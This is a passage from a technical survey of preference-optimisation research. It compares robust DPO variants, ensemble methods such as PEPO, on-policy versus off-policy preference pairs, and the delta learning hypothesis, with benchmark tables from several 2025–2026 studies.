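Other methods leave the data unchanged and try to reduce the harm caused by mismatch. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) train the policy for the worst distribution of prompts, responses and labels within a chosen distance of the dataset. They give two algorithms, each with a different measure of distance.

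KLDPO uses the KL divergence, and its practical form weights each pair in proportion to exp(loss/τ). All pairs have the same DPO loss at the start, so the weights begin equal and later favour the pairs that the policy fits worst. A pair with a loss of 1.31 counts 2.7 times as much as one with a loss of 0.31 at τ = 1, and 22,000 times as much at τ = 0.1. These weights do not measure how likely the policy is to produce the responses. A mislabelled pair tends to have a high loss, so KLDPO may also amplify labelling errors.

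WDPO uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far data points must move to turn one distribution into another. In principle, this lets WDPO consider distributions with responses that the dataset lacks. The practical algorithm approximates this by adding a penalty when the loss is too sensitive to small changes in the input, so it considers only points close to the existing data.

The theory assumes log-linear policies. It also assumes good coverage under every distribution in the chosen range, so it doesn't solve the coverage problem. With n preference pairs, the proven error bound shrinks only as n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for DPO, so halving it takes 16 times as many pairs instead of four times as many.

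The experiments mainly tested changes in preferences, not changes in the source of the responses. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly favoured fearful text, then evaluated it with preferences that increasingly favoured anger. DPO got much worse as the preferences shifted, while both robust versions stayed fairly stable. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on general benchmarks. At τ = 0.005, KLDPO scored higher than DPO on following instructions (0.72 against 0.62) and maths (0.24 against 0.03), but lower on multistep reasoning (0.34 against 0.44). DPO's maths score is so low that the DPO run itself may have damaged the model.

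### Agreement between separately trained policies

PEPO, the method from *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, uses disagreement among several policies. It splits the preference pairs into L parts and trains a separate policy on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. To generate text, it adjusts the policies' probabilities to a common scale, gives each response the lowest of them, and renormalises.

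Suppose three policies give a well-covered response probabilities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.28, and give a response absent from the data 0.40, 0.02 and 0.05. Averaging would leave the absent response more than half as likely as the well-covered one. Taking the minimum gives 0.25 for the well-covered response and 0.02 for the absent one. This is meant to work because the probability of an absent response depends on side effects of training, which should differ from one part of the data to another. The protection fails if all the policies give the same absent response too much probability. Since they share a starting model, the token geometry behind likelihood displacement could well shift their probabilities in the same direction.

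PEPO needs no probabilities from μ, so it suits datasets with responses from proprietary models. Its guarantee depends on how well the data cover the policy one wants to match, rather than every possible policy. If the SFT model produced the pairs in the four-response example, the relevant constant is 2.6 for π*, compared with 20 for all policies. But the proof applies only to a finite table of prompts and responses, and the error bound grows in proportion to the number of possible responses. A language model has so many possible responses that the theorem gives no useful error estimate, though it does explain the mechanism.

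On UltraFeedback, where most responses come from other models, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few epochs and then dropped sharply, while PEPO's rose and stayed level. PEPO used three policies for Llama and two for the 7-billion-parameter models. The comparison below uses each method's best epoch. χ²PO adds a stronger penalty for departing from the reference model, and its guarantee requires the pairs to come from that model.

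| Model | PEPO | χ²PO | DPO with a fine-tuning term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

Using more policies eventually hurts performance, because each one learns from fewer pairs. Training takes no more compute than DPO, but generation takes more, because every policy has to evaluate the text. Exact sampling from the combined distribution gave the best win rate but took the longest, so the main experiments combined the policies token by token. PEPO also doesn't produce a single set of weights, which makes it awkward to follow with further training.

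## When off-policy pairs work as well or better

Training on fresh samples from the policy usually works better than training on a fixed dataset, but several studies from 2025 and 2026 found exceptions. A model learns little from its own samples when they are too similar or when it rarely writes a good response. Pairs from other models can then work better, unless the policy learns to recognise which model wrote a response instead of what makes the response good.

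### Different models, different best sources

In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with two rounds of DPO and varied the source of the pairs in each round. The off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback, which contains responses from a range of other models. For the on-policy pairs, the current policy wrote two responses to each of the same prompts. PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter preference model, labelled both kinds of pairs, so neither source had a better labeller. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

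| Source of pairs | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B (SFT only) | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Off-policy | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| On-policy | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

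Llama, which had already been through preference training, always gained more from its own responses. Zephyr did best when it was trained first on other models' responses and then on its own. Phi-2 always did better with off-policy pairs, but this is weak evidence because most of the differences are not much larger than the standard error, which is up to about 0.8 points for a win rate near 5% on 805 questions.

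Sun and colleagues explain the pattern with two stages. In the *preference injection* stage, the model rarely writes a good response, so its own samples contain little information about what people prefer, and varied responses from other sources are more useful. In the *preference fine-tuning* stage, the model already writes good responses and gains most from high-quality pairs.

They also propose a test for which stage a model is in. For each prompt, the preference model makes four comparisons, pairing each of two responses from the policy with each of two from the off-policy dataset. If the dataset's responses win more often, the policy is in the first stage and should be trained on them. The test needs about 2,000 prompts and takes roughly 3% as much compute as one epoch of training.

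The test is based on an ideal distribution in which a response's probability is proportional to exp(r). The source whose responses win more often is treated as the better approximation to this distribution. This assumes that each source gives its own responses a higher probability than it gives the other source's responses. In practice, the test measures which source has the better responses, but not how varied they are.

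Llama's responses won 62% to 69% of these comparisons and Phi-2's won 23% to 25%. Zephyr's won 40% before training and 66% after a round of off-policy pairs. (The paper's formula for this score reverses the two counts, but its algorithm and results fit only the reading used here.) The test picked the better source in eight of the nine cases. It failed on Zephyr after an on-policy round, when the policy's responses won 58% of the time but off-policy pairs still worked better. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the low quality of the policy's responses, which won 46% of the time in a separate comparison. The two judges evidently disagreed, and the test can't be more reliable than its preference model.

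Off-policy pairs also did better with Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, as the test predicted, although Pythia never scored above 3%. With SLiC-HF's loss, the results were broadly similar, except that Llama's win rate fell from 28.9% to 12.7% when on-policy pairs followed off-policy ones, the order that had worked well for Zephyr.

### Separating contrast from origin

Zephyr's own samples come from the policy, are of lower quality than UltraFeedback's responses, and are more alike within each pair. To separate some of these differences, Sun and colleagues used a third dataset, in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote both responses. These pairs are off-policy for Zephyr and of higher quality than UltraFeedback's, but the two responses are about as similar as those in Zephyr's own pairs, with similarity measured by the difference in log-probability between the two responses.

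| Pairs | Gain from the SFT model | Gain after a round of UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | +12.7 | +3.0 |
| Llama's responses | +5.4 | +8.6 |
| Zephyr's own responses | +5.6 | +12.5 |

In the first round, training on Llama's responses improved Zephyr no more than training on its own much weaker ones. So neither the poor quality of Zephyr's own samples nor their origin can be the main reason they worked badly at first. A lack of contrast within the pairs explains the result better.

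In the second round, Zephyr's own responses had a four-point advantage over Llama's in length-adjusted win rate. But the unadjusted win rates were practically equal (36.9% and 37.0%), so this is only modest evidence that the origin of the responses matters.

*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages, provides clearer evidence that the origin of the pairs matters. EuroLLM-9B gained at most 1.7 points from pairs generated by the smaller aya-3B, and often gained nothing. With its own pairs, it improved in 10 of 14 settings. The same recipe worked for aya-3B in 11 of 14 settings when it trained on its own responses, so the aya pairs weren't useless. They may still have been too weak for a model three times the size.

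### The quality of the preferred response

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, varied the two responses in a pair separately. They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly documented model built on Llama 3.1, and collected five responses per prompt, mostly from other models. A reward model with 27 billion parameters sorted these into five quality tiers. In one set of runs, the worst response was always the dispreferred one and the preferred one varied. In the other, the best response was always preferred and the dispreferred one varied. These are the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 with UltraFeedback prompts:

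| Tier of the response that varied | Preferred response varied | Dispreferred response varied |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 36.5% | – |
| High | 30.9% | 33.6% |
| Medium | 26.7% | 34.2% |
| Low | 25.8% | 34.5% |
| Worst | – | 36.5% |

The SFT model scored 12.7%. Changing the preferred response moved the result by 10.7 points, compared with 2.9 for the dispreferred response. A better preferred response also widens the quality gap between the two responses, so Pan and colleagues built further datasets to separate the two effects. Better preferred responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was held roughly constant, while a wider gap added 0.8 to 1.4 points when the preferred responses were identical.

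Higher-quality preferred responses helped most on AlpacaEval 2. In the runs in the table, they also raised scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, from 56.1% to 62.2% and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 61.4% to 64.8%. Accuracy on GSM8K maths problems stayed between 78.6% and 80.8%.

Their theory gives a reason for the asymmetry. Let π_w be the distribution of preferred responses and π_l that of dispreferred ones, and suppose that the two responses in a pair are independent. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then proportional to

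π_ref(y|x) × (π_w(y|x)/π_l(y|x))^(1/β)

This formula doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model. DPO's implicit reward becomes the logarithm of the ratio between how often a response appears as preferred and how often it appears as dispreferred. Two sets of dispreferred responses can therefore lead to similar policies if they differ only in responses that are rare among the preferred ones.

If β = 1 and the dispreferred responses come from the reference model, the formula reduces to π_w. DPO then reproduces the preferred responses and can't improve on them, which is why Pan and colleagues regard their quality as a ceiling. But most people use a much smaller β. At β = 0.1, the exponent is 10, so if a response is twice as common among the preferred responses as among the dispreferred ones, its probability relative to a response equally common in both increases about 1,000-fold. The policy can then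 differ greatly from the preferred responses, and may be better or worse than them.

### When DPO becomes supervised fine-tuning

In one setting, the dispreferred responses contribute almost nothing to the average update. Suppose that the preferred responses are fixed and the current policy writes a new dispreferred response for every update. If β is small, DPO's weight is close to one half for every pair, and the average step follows

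(β/2) (E[∇log π(y_w|x)] − E[∇log π(y_l|x)])

The second average is zero because y_l is an unselected sample from π, and the policy's probabilities always sum to one. Lowering every response in proportion to how often the policy produces it has no net effect. What remains is supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses. The next term in the approximation adds a weak KL penalty, so Pan and colleagues conclude that this form of online DPO approximately minimises

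−E[log π(y_w|x)] + (β/2) KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In a direct comparison on UltraFeedback prompts, fine-tuning on the best responses scored 35.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and online DPO scored 37.6%. On the smaller Open Assistant 2 dataset, the scores were 18.7% and 19.0%. Generating new responses throughout training improved the scores very little on either dataset.

The result depends on the dispreferred responses being fresh and unselected. Choosing the policy's worst samples, or continuing to use old ones, gives the second average a direction, which can help. When Pan and colleagues mixed in 10% on-policy data, with dispreferred responses selected from the policy's own samples, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, a larger gain than they got from any change in the quality of the dispreferred response. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain. When the preferred responses were poor, adding 10%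 on-policy data helped by only 1.9 points.

### Mixing sources within a pair

In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT. For each prompt, they collected four responses from this model and four from a pool of other models. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored the responses from 0 to 9. Every condition used four pairs per prompt and the same distribution of score gaps, so a difference in measured contrast can't explain the results.

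Pairs with one on-policy and one off-policy response worked best. Averaged over six benchmarks, they beat purely off-policy pairs by 1.38 points and purely on-policy pairs by 2.56, so purely off-policy pairs did about 1.2 points better than purely on-policy ones.

The advantage disappeared when one source always supplied the preferred response:

| Pairs | Average of three benchmarks |
|---|---|
| SFT model, no DPO | 16.9 |
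| One response from each source, either can be preferred | 29.4 |
| Own response always preferred | 23.4 |
| Other model's response always preferred | 15.9 |

He and colleagues call the last result a catastrophic collapse, although it is only one point below the SFT model. They suspect the policy learned a shortcut. If its own responses are always the rejected ones, it can lower the loss by moving away from its usual style, whether or not that style affects quality.

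A difference in the dispreferred responses explains why this result doesn't contradict Pan and colleagues' theorem. Both pair good outside responses with on-policy dispreferred ones, but He and colleagues selected low-scoring responses and generated them before training. The updates that lowered the probability of dispreferred responses therefore had a consistent direction and kept targeting the SFT model's old responses as the policy changed.

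The team's other comparisons support Pan and colleagues' emphasis on quality. At similar score gaps, pairs whose preferred response scored at least 8 did 9.35 points better than pairs whose preferred response scored 6 or less. Pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 did 1.29 points better than pairs with a gap of 1, and 5.42 points better than pairs with a gap of 4 or more.

### Learning from two weak responses

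*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) proposes that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even if both are worse than what it can already write.

The first test used a feature that is easy to count, the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9. Fine-tuning on responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the labels lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it nearly unchanged at 6.1. The policy learned whether the pairs favored more or fewer headings and went far beyond the examples, as the exponent 1/β would suggest.

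For general quality, the gains were much smaller. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of the 3-billion-parameter Llama, which raised its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. Fine-tuning on its own responses lowered the average to 62.7, and reversing the preferences lowered it to 63.2. In another test, they removed all UltraFeedback responses written by models near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's level. DPO on the remaining pairs raised that model's average from 57.8 to 59.0, while fine-tuning on the preferred responses lowered it to 54.0.

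The practical recipe applies the same idea to Tülu-3-8B-SFT. A small model writes every preferred response, an even smaller model from the same family writes every dispreferred response, and no judge is used. The original Tülu 3 recipe collects responses from a pool of strong models and uses GPT-4o to score them, which costs about $10,000.

| Preference pairs | Preferred model's own average | Average after DPO |
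|---|---|---|
| None (Tülu-3-8B-SFT) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | – | 63.0 |

These averages cover 11 benchmarks. GPT-4o preferred the larger model's response in 80.5% of pairs. Relabelling the best dataset with GPT-4o didn't improve the average.

The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model can be called weak because it is no better than Tülu on average, but it scores 63.1 on the MATH benchmark against Tülu's 31.2. Some of the improvement from its pairs could therefore come from knowledge that Tülu lacked. That explanation is less likely for the Llama pairs, because Llama 3.2 3B is slightly worse than Tülu on GSM8K. Its pairs still raised Tülu's accuracy from 76.0% to 81.5%.

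Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairs of Qwen 2.5 models. Results improved as the difference in quality grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Improving the preferred responses also stopped helping much once they reached the starting model's level. Pan and colleagues found that quality had a stronger effect with the same starting model, perhaps because some of their preferred responses were below that level. On AlpacaEval 2, the Qwen 3B pairs reached 36.1%, close to the 36.5% that Pan and colleagues got by pairing the best response with the worst.

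Tülu got worse when it was trained to prefer a 72B model's responses over those of a 32B or 14B model. The probability of both the preferred and dispreferred responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that Tülu was learning to avoid good responses, since even the dispreferred ones were much better than its own.

### Why a difference can be right when both teachers are wrong

Geng and colleagues explain delta learning with a simple classifier. Each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the true one. Two teachers label random points, and the student learns to prefer the better teacher's label. On average, each update moves the student along

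θ_c − θ_r

where θ_c is the better teacher's direction and θ_r the worse teacher's, both scaled to length one.

Suppose the student has a cosine of 0.8 with the true direction, the better teacher 0.5 and the worse teacher 0.3. Their error rates are 20.5%, 33.3% and 40.3%. Imitating either teacher for long enough would make the student worse. But the difference between the teachers has a component of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 along the true direction, which is positive whenever θ_c is the better teacher, however bad both are.

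The rest of the difference comes from the teachers' mistakes. In high dimensions, these are usually almost perpendicular to the student's own, so they add noise without reinforcing what the student already gets wrong. Geng and colleagues prove that the student then improves with high probability if training stops at the right time.

The theorem guarantees an improvement, but it may be small. If the two teachers' mistakes are unrelated, the student in this example can lower its error only from 20.5% to 20.4% before noise dominates. If both teachers err in the same direction, most of the error cancels in the subtraction and the student can reach 11.5%. Two models from the same family probably share many mistakes, which may be one reason they make a useful pair.

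### When the policy learns who wrote the response

A fixed pair of models also differs in ways that have nothing to do with quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculated how much such a difference gives away. Let p_c be the share of the larger model's responses with some feature, such as bullet points, and p_r the share for the smaller model. A classifier that sees only this feature can identify the preferred response with accuracy

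½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|

If the larger model always writes the preferred response, and it uses bullet points in 80% of its responses while the smaller one uses them in 30%, then bullet points alone identify the preferred response with 75% accuracy, counting random guesses when both or neither response has them. More data from the same two models won't lower that accuracy. With a pool of models, each one sometimes writes the preferred response and sometimes the other, so features unrelated to quality tend to cancel out. Bullet points will still predict the preferred response if better models generally use more of them.

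Curci and colleagues tested this on the preference dataset for OLMo-2-1B, which originally contained responses from many models and labels from a language-model judge. They regenerated the responses with one pair of models at a time. The original data raised OLMo-2-1B-SFT's average over four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while the single-pair datasets lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Six other models also improved with the original data. When the chosen responses came from Qwen3-4B and the rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B, three of the six got worse and the others stayed about level or improved much less.

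The original data had both a judge and more generators, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shortcut. In a further test, Curci and colleagues added generators but still labeled the pairs by model size. This recovered part of the loss for most models, which supports their explanation.

It is unclear why Geng and colleagues got such different results. Their Qwen 2.5 pairs matched the original preference data on OLMo-2-7B-SFT (55.0 against 54.8). Curci and colleagues used other generators and mostly smaller students. Some of their generators were far stronger than the student, as in the two pairings that had damaged Tülu. Delta learning evidently works with some pairs of models and students, but nobody can reliably predict which.

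### Where recent open models get their pairs

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the Allen Institute for AI's open models, describes a recipe that combines delta learning with other methods. For the Instruct models, Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred responses and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the dispreferred ones. The dataset also includes multi-turn conversations and pairs labelled by a GPT judge, with a filter on differences in length. According to Curci and colleagues, the Olmo team found that the judged pairs and the delta pairs complement each other.

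The Olmo 3 Think models go through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO on high-contrast pairs, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning improved them more after DPO than directly after supervised fine-tuning. This resembles Zephyr's best sequence, in which training on other models' responses prepared the policy to learn from its own.

In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use their model's own responses but avoid online training. OffSeeker is a research agent built on Qwen3-8B that answers difficult questions by searching the web. The team first fine-tuned it on 33,000 successful search records, most from proprietary models. The fine-tuned model then attempted each task several times, a language-model judge scored the attempts, and the team paired the best two with the worst two, producing about 21,000 pairs for DPO.

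| Benchmark | OffSeeker, SFT | OffSeeker, DPO | WebExplorer-8B, online RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

DPO improved every score by 1.0 to 3.9 points, and the final model beat WebExplorer on three of the six benchmarks. The pairs were on-policy at the start of DPO, so these results are evidence about offline training, not about training on responses from other models.

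Offline training is attractive for such agents because online training is slow and expensive. In the team's own test, 50 steps of GRPO cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. But the paper doesn't compare DPO with a full online run from the same SFT model, and results it cites for another agent suggest that online training can add much more. Reinforcement learning raised the BrowseComp-ZH score of that agent, the 30-billion-parameter WebSailor-v2, from 28.3 to 44.1.

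### Which explanation fits

Weak starting models explain part of the pattern, including why Zephyr and Phi-2 gained less from their own samples than Llama did. Kim and colleagues' theory also predicts that on-policy training can fail when the first batch is too small to make up for the model's poor coverage. But weakness alone doesn't explain why pairs from the stronger Llama were no better for Zephyr in the first round.

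Too little contrast explains that result. Sun and colleagues drew only two responses per prompt, so many of their on-policy pairs must have been close in quality. Drawing more responses and pairing a good one with a clearly worse one, as Xiao and colleagues did, would increase the contrast without requiring other models. Part of the apparent advantage of off-policy data may therefore come from comparing it with on-policy sampling that drew only two responses per prompt.

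Contrast in scores can't explain the results in *AIR*, because every condition had the same score gaps. The other models may instead have supplied knowledge or ways of answering that Tülu's own samples lacked. The clearest tests of delta learning also fit this explanation, since the gains were small when the model's own responses were the preferred ones and much larger when the pairs came from models with different strengths.
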